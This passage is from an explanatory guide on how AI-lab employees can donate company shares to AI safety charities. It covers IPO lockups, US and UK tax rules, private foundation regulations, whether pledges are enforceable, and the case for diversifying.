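| 14 November | 777 million | just under $20 the day before | up 12.6% |

*Facebook Stock (FB) Closed Down As Lockup Expired* (Kim, 2012) gives the August price, and *Facebook Unlocks Employee Shares* (NCEO, 2012) gives the October figures. The October release was of employees' shares and came two days late because the stock exchanges had closed.

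Facebook's share price rose sharply when the largest batch of locked-up shares was released (Damodaran, 2012). One likely reason is that investors had sold in advance. The price had reached $23.23 after the company's results, then fallen to $19.86 by the day before the release (Ogg, 2012, *Facebook Awaits Mother Of All Lock-ups*).

If an employee had promised a charity 10,000 shares, the gift would have been worth $380,000 at the offering price and about $210,000 on 31 October. Only about $9,000 of that $170,000 shortfall came from that morning's 4% drop. The rest had built up while the employee was unable to sell, and for a charity this waiting period is a much greater risk than the day it ends.

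### The GoPro exception

Underwriters can release shares from a lockup early, as they did for a charity in 2014. GoPro, a camera maker, went public that June at $24 a share. In early October, its founder, Nicholas Woodman, and his wife Jill announced a gift of about 5.8 million shares to a new donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *GoPro Founders Give $500-Million to Silicon Valley Community Foundation* (2014).

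CNNMoney's *GoPro angers investors with charity gift* (2014) reported that JPMorgan let the fund sell its GoPro shares from 3 October, nearly two months before managers and directors could sell theirs. Other shareholders had not expected this. On 2 October the stock fell by as much as 14%, according to The Independent, before closing down 7% at $85.40, which made the gift worth about $495 million.

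The lockup already permitted genuine gifts under some conditions, according to a law firm quoted by SGB Online that was looking for investors to represent. The fund needed the bank's permission because it wanted to be able to sell the shares. Donors and charities can easily miss that a lockup may let an employee give shares to a charity but still prevent the charity from selling them.

By the end of 2015, GoPro's stock was trading below its offering price of $24. The 5.8 million shares were then worth less than $140 million, so a fund that had kept them all would have lost at least 72% of their October 2014 value. The exception annoyed investors for a day or two, but a fund that sold promptly would have avoided nearly all of that loss, potentially saving more than $350 million for charity.

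Large donors at other companies could reasonably ask for the same treatment, but charities shouldn't rely on them getting it. *Early Release from Lockup* (Kelly, Lv and Twite, 2024) found that underwriters release shares early only after outside investors know as much about the company as insiders do. Outside investors are least likely to know that much in the first months after a listing.

### When a sale slips by nine months

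Delays do the most damage to groups that hire staff because they expect money by a certain date. Suppose a safety group has $1.5 million in the bank on 1 January 2027 and spends $150,000 a month. A donor at OpenAI has promised it $2 million of stock. Both expect the company to list in early April and the donor to be free to sell on about 1 October, after a 180-day lockup. The group's cash would last until the end of October, so it seems to have a month to spare.

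Now the company postpones its listing until January 2028, and the lockup ends around 1 July instead. Nothing else changes, including the share price.

| Date | Cash if the sale is on time | Cash if it slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 1 October 2027, after any gift | $2.15 million | $150,000 |
| 1 November 2027 | $2 million | nothing |
| 1 July 2028, before the late gift | $800,000 | $1.2 million short |
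| 1 July 2028, after the late gift | $800,000 | $800,000 |

The group ends up with the same $800,000 either way if someone lends it $1.2 million without interest for the eight months in between. Few small nonprofits can borrow that much against a promised donation. The donor might be able to borrow against the shares, as wealthy holders sometimes do. Luke Nosek, a SpaceX director, had pledged 2.4 million of his shares in the company as security for personal debts before it listed. But the employer or the lockup terms may prohibit such borrowing, and the donor would still owe the lender the full amount if the shares fell.

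Without a loan, the group has to cut spending, and the later it learns of the delay, the deeper the cut. If it learned on 1 April 2027, it would have $1.05 million to last 15 months, or $70,000 a month, and would have to cut its budget by just over half. If the donor didn't mention the delay until 1 July, the group would have $600,000 for a year and would have to cut its budget by two thirds.

The sale may come later than July 2028. A lockup that ends around 1 July could easily expire during the blackout before second-quarter results, and the donor then couldn't sell until the results came out, perhaps in August. Each extra month would cost the group another $150,000 at its original rate of spending.

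## US tax and legal rules for giving private shares

A donor who is free to transfer shares still has to decide whether to give the shares or sell them and give the cash, and what kind of charity to give to. In the example below, the wrong choice costs the charity a fifth of the money or the donor most of the tax saving.

The relevant federal taxes are capital gains tax, which applies to the increase in a share's value since the owner acquired it, and income tax, which applies to the donor's yearly income. A charitable deduction reduces the donor's taxable income. State taxes are additional, and the figures below exclude them.

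### Three routes for the same shares

A donor can sell the shares and give the cash, give the shares to a public charity, or give them to a private foundation. A gift to a donor-advised fund counts as a gift to a public charity. The limits in the table come from Merrill's *Charitable vehicles comparison* (2026) and apply to shares that the donor has owned for more than a year. They are percentages of adjusted gross income, which is roughly a person's taxable income before charitable deductions.

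| Route | Deduction base | Yearly limit | Capital gains tax for the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, then give cash to a public charity | Cash given | 60% of income | On the whole gain |
| Give shares to a public charity or donor-advised fund | Market value | 30% | None |
| Give listed shares to a private foundation | Market value | 20% | None |
| Give private shares to a private foundation | Original cost, or market value if lower | 20% | None |

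If a gift exceeds the limit, the donor can deduct the excess over the next five years. The limit for cash gifts to a private foundation is 30%.

*Donating IPO stock to charity*, a guide from the donor-advised fund sponsor DAFgiving360, gives the example of an employee with an income of $1 million who paid $50,000 for shares now worth $300,000. The guide applies a 20% tax rate to the gain. The employee would normally also owe a 3.8% federal tax on investment income, so the table below uses 23.8%.

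| Route | Charity receives | Tax saved by the deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Sell, then give cash to a public charity | $240,500 | $82,425 |
| Give shares to a public charity or donor-advised fund | $300,000 of shares | $103,250 |
| Give listed shares to a private foundation | $300,000 of shares | $103,250, over two years |
| Give private shares to a private foundation | $300,000 of shares | $15,750 |

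An employee who sells the shares first owes $59,500 in tax on the $250,000 gain, which leaves $240,500 for the charity. Under rules that began in 2026, the first 0.5% of income that a donor gives earns no deduction. The table assumes an income of $1 million throughout, although a sale would increase it, so $5,000 of the gift is not deductible. Each remaining dollar saves a top-rate taxpayer 35 cents. If the employee gives the shares directly to a public charity, the charity gets $59,500 more and the donor saves about $21,000 more through the deduction.

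The private foundation is a poor choice while the company is unlisted, because the employee can deduct only the $50,000 that the shares cost, which reduces the tax saving by $87,500. Once the company lists, the employee can deduct their market value, though possibly not while a lockup or another resale limit applies. The foundation also pays 1.39% tax on its investment income, or about $3,500 if it sold the shares at once.

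Donors at Anthropic who want their own foundations therefore had a good reason to wait for the company to go public, and OpenAI's staff still do. A donor-advised fund avoids the problem because, according to DAFgiving360, donors can deduct the full market value of private business interests.

The income limits affect AI employees more than most donors, because their shares can be worth many times their salary. Suppose an engineer with an income of $500,000 gives $5 million of shares to a donor-advised fund. The engineer can deduct at most $150,000 a year, or $900,000 over the year of the gift and the next five years. The other $4.1 million never reduces their tax. To deduct the full $5 million in those six years, the engineer would need an average income of about $2.8 million, perhaps from selling other shares.

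The deduction hardly matters for the Anthropic founders, whose pledges average about $17 billion each. The exemption from capital gains tax has no income limit and would save each of them about $4 billion if their shares had cost almost nothing.

### What changed in 2026

Congress passed the new rules in July 2025. Before they took effect, a top-rate taxpayer saved 37 cents in tax for each dollar given, starting with the first dollar. Under the old rules, the employee in the example would have saved $111,000 by giving the shares to a public charity, so the changes reduce the saving by $7,750, or about 7%.

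Donors who give every year lose more deductions than those who give occasionally, because the 0.5% threshold applies each year. If the employee gave $60,000 of shares a year for five years, they would lose $5,000 of deductions each year. If they gave $300,000 at once, they would lose $5,000 only once and save $7,000 in tax. Donors can therefore make one large gift to a donor-advised fund and recommend grants from it over several years. Safety groups may not receive the money any sooner, since the donor has already received the deduction.

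The changes mostly help small donors. People who take the standard deduction previously got no tax benefit from their gifts, but can now deduct up to $1,000 of cash donations a year, or $2,000 for a married couple. Gifts to donor-advised funds and most private foundations don't qualify. Congress also made the 60% limit for cash gifts permanent. Companies, however, can now deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 1% of taxable income.

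Giving the shares to a public charity is still usually the best route for a donor whose shares have risen a lot in value.

### Which awards a donor can give

Employees can't yet give away much of what they call their equity. Fidelity Charitable's *Using Restricted Stock and Other Equity Awards for Tax-Smart Giving* explains that employees can't transfer unvested stock units, and that most company plans don't let them give ordinary stock options to charity. Employees also can't transfer incentive stock options, a type with special tax treatment, during their lifetime. In each case, the employee has to wait until the award becomes shares.

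Employees should usually hold their shares for more than a year before donating them. Until then, the deduction is the lower of the shares' tax cost and their value on the day of the gift. For stock units, the tax cost is the share price at vesting, because the employee has already paid income tax on that amount. The yearly deduction limit is 50% of income, which is higher than the limit for shares held longer.

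Suppose an engineer's units turned into shares at Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026, when the stock was worth $100. The lockup ends in May 2027, but the engineer can't deduct any gain since the listing until after 19 November 2027. If the stock reaches $150, the engineer can deduct $100 a share for a gift in June or $150 for a gift in December. If the stock has instead fallen to $60, the engineer should probably sell, use the $40 loss to reduce tax on other gains, and give the cash. The charity would receive $60 a share whether the engineer gave stock or cash.

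When an employee exercises incentive stock options, the difference between the exercise price and the share's value is exempt from ordinary income tax but counts towards the alternative minimum tax, a parallel calculation that affects some people with large tax breaks. Someone who pays $1 a share for 10,000 shares worth $31 each adds $300,000 to their income under that calculation, which could cost them up to $84,000 at the 28% rate. If they later sold the shares, they could use the $31 value as their cost under the parallel rules and perhaps recover some of the tax. Fidelity Charitable warns that donors lose this benefit if they give the shares away, so a donor who also owns ordinary low-cost shares would often do better to give those.

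To get the full deduction, the donor must hold the shares for more than a year after exercising the option and two years after the company granted it. An earlier gift can also create an income tax bill, even though the donor receives no cash.

Qualified small business stock can reverse the usual advice, because an owner who holds it for long enough can sell without paying federal tax on some or all of the gain. These are shares that an investor or employee gets directly from a small US company. Foley & Lardner's *QSBS Stacking* puts the limit on the tax-free gain at $10 million per company, or ten times the cost of the shares if that is more. The $10 million rises to $15 million for stock issued after 4 July 2025.

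If owners can sell their shares tax-free, they gain nothing by giving the shares instead. They can give the same amount in cash and deduct up to 60% of their income rather than 30%. If they also own shares without this exemption, it is better to give those and keep the tax-free ones to sell.

Few people at the big labs will qualify for the small business stock exemption. According to BDO's *Qualified Small Business Stock*, the company's gross assets could not exceed $50 million when it issued the shares, or $75 million for shares issued after 4 July 2025. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, so probably only shares from its first few months qualify. A $10 million exemption could cover much of an early employee's holding but would make little difference to a founder with $21 billion of stock.

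Staff at newer AI companies can exclude gains from tax sooner. FBT Gibbons, a law firm, notes that owners of stock issued after 4 July 2025 can exclude half of the gain after three years and three quarters after four. They pay 31.8% on the rest, or about 16% of the whole gain after three years and 8% after four. Giving the shares still saves that tax, but it saves less than giving ordinary stock.

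### Appraisals and gifts made too close to a sale

A donor who gives private shares needs a qualified appraiser to estimate their market value. DAFgiving360 says this applies to gifts above $5,000. The donor can't get the appraisal more than 60 days before the gift, and must have it by the due date of that year's tax return, including any extension. Listed shares normally don't need an appraisal, but they may if a lockup temporarily bars the donor from selling them, because the quoted price is for shares that the owner can sell immediately.

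The appraiser may then apply a marketability discount. If the employee's $300,000 of shares had six months of lockup left and the appraiser took off 20%, the deduction would start from $240,000 and the employee would save $21,000 less in tax. The donor bears this cost, since the charity would still receive every share.

A section 409A appraisal, which a company obtains to price its stock options, is a poor substitute for an appraisal made for the gift. In memorandum 202152018, released in 2021, the IRS's lawyers considered the case of a founder who put shares into a trust while negotiating to sell the company. The founder had already received five offers but valued the shares using a 409A appraisal that was about seven months old and did not reflect the offers. The lawyers concluded that the valuation was so inadequate that the trust lost its favourable gift-tax treatment altogether.

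The trust was meant to pass wealth to heirs rather than to charity, and the memorandum is not binding precedent. But a lab employee could easily make the same mistake by using an old company appraisal just before a tender offer or funding round at a much higher price.

The Tax Court case *Estate of Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023) concerned a gift of shares to charity. Scott Hoensheid and his two brothers owned a metal-treatment company in Michigan and agreed to sell it to a private equity firm. Hoensheid wanted to give some of his shares to Fidelity Charitable, but told an adviser he would rather wait as long as possible in case the sale fell through. He completed the gift two days before the sale closed in July 2015.

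The court decided that by then the sale was practically certain. Hoensheid had in effect sold the shares and given away the proceeds, so he and his wife owed capital gains tax on them. They also lost their entire deduction of about $3.3 million because of flaws in the appraisal. The appraiser worked for the investment bank that was advising on the sale, seldom valued companies, and gave the wrong date for the gift. Fidelity Charitable still received about $2.9 million from the sale.

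A donor can avoid the first problem by giving the shares while the sale could still realistically fail, and by leaving the charity free to keep them. An employee at a private lab who has already accepted a tender offer may be too late. Gifts of listed stock are much safer. A donor-advised fund usually sells such stock promptly, but according to DAFgiving360, the danger comes from an arrangement that legally requires the fund to sell.

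### Unlisted shares in the UK

UK donors don't pay capital gains tax on shares they give to charity, but HMRC's *HS342 Charitable giving (2026)* (2026) limits income tax relief to listed shares and a few similar investments. A London engineer who pays tax at 45% could therefore save £45,000 in income tax by giving a UK charity £100,000 of Anthropic stock, but would save none by giving the same amount of OpenAI stock.

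If the company allows a sale, the engineer may do better to sell first. If the shares cost the engineer nothing and capital gains tax is 24%, the engineer has £76,000 left to give, and the charity can reclaim £19,000 through Gift Aid, the UK scheme for cash donations. The charity gets £95,000 instead of £100,000, but the engineer gets £23,750 of tax relief and could give that away too. These reliefs no longer cover gifts to charities outside the UK, so a safety group in California wouldn't qualify.

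### Foundation rules that bear on concentration

US law taxes private foundations that pay out too little, own too much of a business, invest recklessly or do business with their donors. These rules mostly don't stop a foundation from keeping nearly all its money in one AI company.

| Rule | Private foundation | Donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out about 5% of assets a year | Yes | No |
| Limit on business holdings | Yes | Yes |
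| Tax on imprudent investments | Yes, but not on donated shares | No |
| Tax on self-dealing | Yes | No, but other rules restrict payments to donors |

The 5% payout rule does the most to make a foundation sell shares. Under the regulation in Counsel Stack's *§ 53.4942(a)-2*, a foundation values its listed shares monthly and uses the average for the year, but values unlisted shares once a year. Grants and reasonable running costs count towards the 5%, and the foundation has until the end of the following year to spend the money. PKF O'Connor Davies, an accounting firm, gives the tax on any shortfall as 30%, rising to 100% if the foundation doesn't correct it.

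Averaging can make a slump worse for a foundation. Suppose it owns a million Anthropic shares, which average $100 in 2027 and then fall to $40. It must still pay out $5 million by the end of 2028, which is 5% of the shares' average value in 2027. If it has no other money, it will have to sell 125,000 shares instead of the 50,000 needed at the old price. A foundation that gave more than 5% in earlier years has some protection, because it can count the excess toward its required payouts for up to five years.

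The valuation rules also make little allowance for shares that are hard to sell. A foundation can reduce the quoted value of a very large or restricted holding, but the IRS's *Valuation of assets* caps the total reduction at 10%, half the 20% estimated earlier for a six-month lockup. The IRS also excludes pledges to a foundation from the payout calculation, even when they are legally enforceable. If the Anthropic founders set up foundations but kept their shares, those foundations would owe no payout on the pledges.

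Public charities, unlike private foundations, don't have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. OpenAI's nonprofit has historically filed with the IRS as a public charity, which explains how the OpenAI Foundation could make only about $41 million in grants in 2025. A private foundation with $167 billion in assets would have had to pay out around $8 billion.

**The limit on business holdings.** A foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. These insiders, called "disqualified persons" in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code § 4943*, include major donors, their families and the foundation's managers. A foundation that owns no more than 2% of the company's voting stock and 2% of its value is exempt, whatever its insiders own.

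The rule limits how much of a company a foundation can own, regardless of how much of the foundation's portfolio is in that company. A foundation with $1 billion entirely in Anthropic shares would own less than 0.1% of the company, so it could keep all of them indefinitely.

The limit might matter if all seven Anthropic founders gave to a single foundation. Their pledged shares come to about 10% of the company, and the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. If those votes counted, the foundation could keep only the 2% and would have to sell about 1.1 billion shares. But regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors, so the special share may not count, and the foundation might then not have to sell any shares. Seven separate foundations could keep many more shares, since each would normally count only one founder's votes.

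A foundation that is given more of a company's stock than it may hold has five years to sell the excess. The IRS's *IRC Section 4943(c)(7), Extension of period to dispose of certain assets* explains that the foundation can get five more years if the gift was unusually large and complex and it has tried hard to sell. Excess holdings are taxed first at 10% of their value, then at 200% if the foundation still doesn't sell. The Council on Foundations' *Excess Business Holdings Rules for Donor-Advised Funds* notes that the same limit applies to each donor-advised fund, but apparently not to shares that the sponsoring charity holds in its own investment pool.

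**Imprudent investments.** The IRS taxes a foundation 10% a year on an investment that jeopardises its charitable purposes. To avoid the tax, managers must use ordinary care and prudence when they invest, including considering the need to diversify. A later loss doesn't make a prudent investment taxable.

Donated shares are exempt from this tax, according to Missouri Southern State University's *Reg. 53.4944-1 Initial Taxes*, which reproduces the federal regulation. A foundation could therefore receive $100 million of Anthropic stock, keep it all and not owe the tax even if the stock lost 80% of its value. If it sold bonds to buy another $10 million of the stock, its managers might have to defend the decision. The regulation also lists buying put options among the methods that deserve close scrutiny, even though a foundation might buy them to insure itself against a fall in the stock.

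The federal exemption doesn't release managers from state law. Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which requires charities to diversify unless special circumstances make it better not to. It also requires them to decide within a reasonable time whether to keep donated property. These duties give a board a much stronger reason to sell than the federal tax does, although a donor's stated wish to keep the shares can weigh against a sale.

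Self-dealing rules generally bar a private foundation from trading with its insiders, even at a fair price. If Anthropic's stock collapsed, a founder couldn't make up their foundation's loss by buying its shares at the old price, though they could give it more money. A company that counts as an insider can still buy back its own shares from the foundation if it offers the same terms to every holder of that class of shares.

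### When a pledge is binding

US courts decide whether a charitable pledge is enforceable mainly under contract law, which varies by state. The donor must first have made a promise rather than merely announced an intention. *Enforceability of Charitable Pledges* (Park, 2015) explains that in California the charity must then show either that it gave something in return or that it relied on the promise to its detriment. A commitment to name a building or scholarship after the donor can count as something given in return.

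A safety group will more often have to argue that it relied on the donor's promise. Suppose a donor signs a $2 million pledge, knowing that the group will use it to hire two researchers. If the donor withdraws after the group has hired them, the group has a reasonable case. It almost certainly wouldn't have one if the donor had only mentioned at dinner that they hoped to give $2 million after the lockup.

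The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has recommended enforcing charitable pledges without proof that the charity relied on them. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found that only New Jersey and Iowa seem to have adopted that rule without qualification. But courts elsewhere have often worked hard to find some reliance or exchange, because they regard private giving as good for society. A charity with a signed promise is therefore in a stronger position than it would be if courts applied the formal rules strictly.

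Charities may still be reluctant to sue over an unpaid pledge. In 2016 Duke University filed a claim against the estate of Aubrey McClendon, an energy executive, for the unpaid part of his $18.75 million pledge, but later withdrew the claim. A small AI safety group has even more to lose from suing a donor, since its other supporters may work at the same company.

The Anthropic founders' revocable pledges would probably fail at the first step, and no named charity could claim to have relied on them. The same is true of the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Park notes that it is explicitly a moral commitment rather than a contract.

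Donors who plan to give through a private foundation have a tax reason not to make legally binding pledges in their own names. If the foundation pays a debt that its donor legally owes, the payment counts as self-dealing, even if all the money goes to a charity. The foundation can make the pledge itself, but then the safety group has a claim only against the foundation, and whether it gets paid depends on the assets the donor has already put in.

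## The case for selling early and diversifying

When a charity receives a large block of one company's shares, the usual advice is to sell them soon and buy a broad mix of investments. Supporters point out that investors earn nothing extra for the added risk of owning a single stock, and that a charity can usually sell donated shares without paying capital gains tax.

Financial planners are giving similar advice to the donors themselves. In *Charitable giving after Buffett* (Almazora, 2026), Robert Westley of the bank Northern Trust urged newly rich Anthropic employees to start with the "core capital that you really need to reserve" for their own lives. Jody King of Fiduciary Trust Company tells clients "not to give away too much" and to plan for what happens if the stock stays at $83, falls or rises before they can sell.

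Many Anthropic employees seem to favor selling early. Advisers quoted in 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), a Chinese business report, found staff very confident in the company but eager to get cash because they feared large price swings. Each co-founder sold about $280 million of stock at the offering price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), though that was only about 1.4% of an average founder's holding. The stock closed at $81.91 on 24 November, 27% below its first trade.

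### Why the extra risk earns nothing

An investor who owns hundreds of companies loses little when one fails, so diversified investors will buy a share without demanding a higher expected return for that risk. Someone who owns only one company faces the same share price, and so bears much more risk without being compensated for it. Investors do demand a higher return for risks they can't diversify away, such as a recession that hurts nearly every company.

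Suppose the stock market is expected to return 5 percentage points a year more than cash with a volatility of 18%, and an AI stock has a volatility of 60% and a correlation of 0.5 with the market. The stock then moves 1.67% on average for each 1% move in the market (0.5 × 60 ÷ 18), so under the standard pricing model it should beat cash by 8.3 points a year. A charity could get the same expected return, with a volatility of 30% instead of 60%, by borrowing at the cash rate and putting 1.67 times its money into an index fund. Few charities would do this, but the comparison shows how much of the single stock's risk comes with no expected reward.

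The argument assumes that the market price is roughly right. A donor with good reason to think AI shares are underpriced would expect a higher return from holding them.

The case for selling early is stronger for charities than for donors, because donors owe tax on their gains. An engineer who paid nothing for $1 million of shares has about $762,000 to reinvest after selling them, while a donor-advised fund would have the full $1 million. An engineer who has not yet chosen which safety groups to support can therefore give the shares to a donor-advised fund now, let it sell them, and choose later.

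Wealthier donors sometimes use a charitable remainder trust, which can sell the shares without an immediate tax bill, pay the donor an income for years and leave the rest to charity. Alvina Lo of BNY Wealth told Almazora that her clients often combine one with a donor-advised fund or foundation. The trust diversifies the money well, but a safety group might wait decades to receive any of it.

### How single stocks have done

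Most individual stocks have done worse than cash. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied the 26,000 stocks that entered a standard US database between 1926 and 2015. *Why Indexing Works* (2015, later revised) reports his finding that 58% of them returned less over their full time on the market than Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. The best 4% account for the market's entire gain, and 86 companies produced half of the $32 trillion total.

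Bessembinder and three colleagues found much the same worldwide in *Long-Term Shareholder Returns* (2023), which covers 64,000 stocks between 1990 and 2020. About 55% of the US stocks and 57% of the non-US stocks returned less than Treasury bills.

A stock can have a high average return and still be likely to trail cash. Suppose a stock is expected to beat cash by 10 percentage points a year, with 60% volatility and continuous compounding. After ten years, the average result is about 2.7 times what cash would have produced, but the median is only 0.45 times, because a few enormous winners pull up the average. Roughly two thirds of such stocks would trail cash. Someone who picks a few stocks at random will probably miss the winners that an owner of the whole market would hold.

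In *The Agony and the Ecstasy* (2014), Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan examined every company that had been in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US stocks, at any time since 1980. About 40% of them suffered a catastrophic loss, meaning that the stock fell at least 70% from its peak and recovered little of that. Among technology companies, the share was 57%.

This definition counts a stock that rises from $1 to $100 and then settles at $25 as a catastrophic loss, although its first investors have 25 times their money. But a safety group that hired staff when the stock was at $100 would face the full 75% fall, so measuring losses from the peak is a sensible starting point for budgeting.

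Both samples also include many small companies, which fail more often than large ones. Anthropic is among the most valuable companies in the world and probably has a better chance of survival than the average technology firm. Its size offers less protection against a fall in its share price, which already reflects very high hopes. In a recent case, shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras had fallen sharply six months after it listed, hurting employees who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

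Selling early can also be very expensive. Anthropic's share price rose roughly tenfold between its funding rounds of March 2025 and May 2026, so a charity that sold $1 million of Anthropic stock at the March 2025 price would have missed about $9 million in gains. Nobody could have known that in advance, and Bessembinder's figures suggest that the same bet would have paid off with few companies. But those figures don't show that a charity should sell all its stock.

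### How much to keep

The case for selling early depends partly on how quickly the returns to grants diminish. A funder with $10 million supports its best projects first, and the next $10 million goes to somewhat weaker ones. Losing half the budget therefore does more harm than gaining the same amount does good.

Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly the good done by an extra dollar falls as the budget grows. If it is 1, doubling the budget halves the good that one more dollar does. If it is 2, doubling the budget cuts that good to a quarter. If it is 0, every dollar does the same amount of good, and the funder should care only about the average return.

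In 1969 the economist Robert Merton worked out how much of an investor's wealth should go into a risky asset when the alternative is cash:

*share of wealth to hold = excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)*

The excess return is how much the asset is expected to beat cash by each year, and the variance is the volatility squared. With a 10% excess return and 60% volatility, the variance is 0.36. A charity with risk aversion of 1 should hold 0.10 ÷ 0.36, or 28% of its wealth, in the stock, and one with risk aversion of 2 should hold half that, or 14%.

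The rule comes from setting the benefit of a higher return against the harm from risk. If the charity holds a fraction *f* of its wealth in the stock, the holding is worth as much to it as a guaranteed extra return of:

*f × excess return − ½ × risk aversion × f² × variance*

The benefit grows in proportion to *f*, but the harm grows with its square. A charity with risk aversion of 1 gains the equivalent of 1.4 percentage points a year over cash if it holds 28% of its portfolio in the stock. If it holds 100%, it is the equivalent of 8 points a year worse off than in cash, even though the stock has a higher average return.

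The table shows the rule's answers at 60% volatility.

| Expected excess return | Risk aversion 0.5 | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 28% | 14% | 7% |
| 10% a year | 56% | 28% | 14% |
| 20% a year | everything | 56% | 28% |

A charity with risk aversion of 1 would need to expect the stock to beat cash by 36 percentage points a year to justify putting all its money in it. Boards that keep all their donated shares seldom claim to expect a margin close to that.

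Merton's rule assumes that the investor can always trade for free, that prices never jump, that the return and volatility are known and constant, and that risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth. Lab equity breaks most of these assumptions. A lockup prevents trading, and Anthropic's price can jump. It fell about 13% to $76 on 24 November, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported no clear cause. An owner who can't sell during a fall should generally hold less than the rule implies.

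The rule also covers all of a donor's wealth, including future earnings. An Anthropic engineer's salary and unvested stock units depend on the same company as their shares, so their exposure to it may be far above 28% even after they sell most of what they own. Tax is a reason to delay selling for a donor who plans to keep the proceeds, since selling costs up to 23.8% of the gain, but it gives a charity no reason to wait.

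The expected return is the hardest number to estimate. If a stock's volatility is 60%, four years of prices give an estimate of its yearly return with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and reducing that to 10 points would take 36 years of prices. Anthropic's past growth is therefore little help in choosing between the 5%, 10% and 20% rows of the table, and a donor who picks 20% is relying on a view about AI rather than on past share prices.

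### Whether small donors should take more risk

These calculations treat each donor as the only funder of AI safety. One objection is that the whole pool of money for a cause is what matters. Writers who have explored this objection include Paul Christiano in *Risk aversion and investment (for altruists)* (2013), Brian Tomasik in *When Should Altruists Be Financially Risk-Averse?* and Michael Dickens in *Uncorrelated Investments for Altruists* (2020).

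If all donors together have $20 billion for AI safety and an engineer has $1 million, the total changes by only 0.005% whether the engineer's money doubles or disappears. That is too little to affect how much good another dollar does, so the engineer would have almost no reason to fear risk and should seek the highest average return. A person saving for their own retirement can't reason this way, because they will have to live on their own savings.

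This reasoning works only if the engineer's shares don't rise and fall with everyone else's. If other safety donors also own Anthropic, the engineer loses money just as the other donors cut their grants, when each remaining dollar is most valuable. For a small donor, the benefit of moving one more dollar from cash into the stock is proportional to:

*excess return − risk aversion × variance × fraction of the whole pool already in the stock*

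With a 10% excess return, 60% volatility and risk aversion of 1, the net benefit of holding shares rather than selling them reaches zero when 28% of the pool is in Anthropic. A small donor should keep all their shares if the proportion is lower and sell them all if it is higher, regardless of the size of their fortune.

Nobody knows what share of AI safety funding is held in Anthropic stock, but a rough estimate is possible. If the Anthropic founders honour half of their pledge and a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the field has a claim on about $5.9 billion of the company's stock. Keeping that stock below 28% of all safety funding would take around $15 billion in other assets. Pollard reported that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014, and many of the other large safety donors also hold technology shares. On these assumptions, an Anthropic engineer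 should sell their shares.

The reply to Christiano, Tomasik and Dickens depends on a guess about how much the seven founders will give to safety. If they gave 1% instead of 10%, their contribution would be $590 million, and $1.5 billion of other money would be enough to make holding reasonable. The reply is still a better guide for Anthropic's staff than the assumption that their shares are a tiny, independent part of the pool, because hundreds of colleagues who favor similar causes own the same stock.

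The objection is much more convincing for a donor whose wealth has little to do with AI. Someone who owns a private chain of dental clinics can take a large risk with money meant for AI safety, since a bad year for dentistry won't affect the other funders. The objection is less convincing for anyone who supplies half of one small group's budget, because that group will lose staff if the donor's shares collapse, even though the wider field may have billions.

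### When Anthropic's shareholders can sell

Some of Anthropic's staff could start diversifying on the first day of trading, when they could sell up to 10% of their shares, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that directors, officers, staff and consultants could sell up to 315 million shares that day, and listed the later share releases.

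| Date | Further shares that leave the lockup |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

These totals cover several kinds of holder, so an individual donor has to check their own agreement. 虎嗅网 reported that most ordinary employees must also sell through a 10b5-1 trading plan and wait 60 days after adopting it. That is twice the legal minimum. An engineer who wants to make the first sale on 18 May 2027 would need to adopt a plan by 19 March.

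The danger of holding a volatile stock for several more months is a stronger reason to sell at the first chance than the extra supply of shares, which MarketWatch argued could push the price down. The earlier research on lockups found average falls of only 1% or 2%.

### Hedging shares that the owner can't sell

A hedge is an investment that gains value when the shares fall. A charity that is free to sell its shares rarely needs one, because selling removes the risk more cheaply and triggers little or no tax. Hedges are mainly for donors who can't sell yet or would owe a lot of tax if they did.

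Shareholders who most want to hedge often can't. Lockup agreements commonly ban hedging as well as selling, since a bank that sells protection will usually cover itself by selling the stock short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Many listed companies also forbid employees to trade options on company stock or pledge it as security for a loan. For shares in a private company such as OpenAI, there may be nobody willing to offer a hedge at a reasonable price.

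US tax law sets another limit. Under the constructive-sale rule (section 1259), owners who get rid of nearly all of a share's risk and possible gain owe tax as if they had sold it.

| Hedge | Main cost | Risk that remains | Constructive sale? | During a lockup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put option | The price of the option | A fall as far as the floor | No, if used alone | Usually banned |
| Collar | Gains above a cap | A fall as far as the floor | Yes, if floor and cap are too close | Usually banned |
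| Prepaid forward | The bank's margin and gains above a cap | A fall as far as the floor | Yes, if the terms fix the shares to deliver | Usually banned |
| Exchange fund | Fees and a seven-year wait | A fall in the whole pool | No | Usually banned, as it transfers the shares |
| Short position in a related stock | Borrowing fees and possible losses | Anything that hurts only the donor's company | Generally no | Sometimes allowed |

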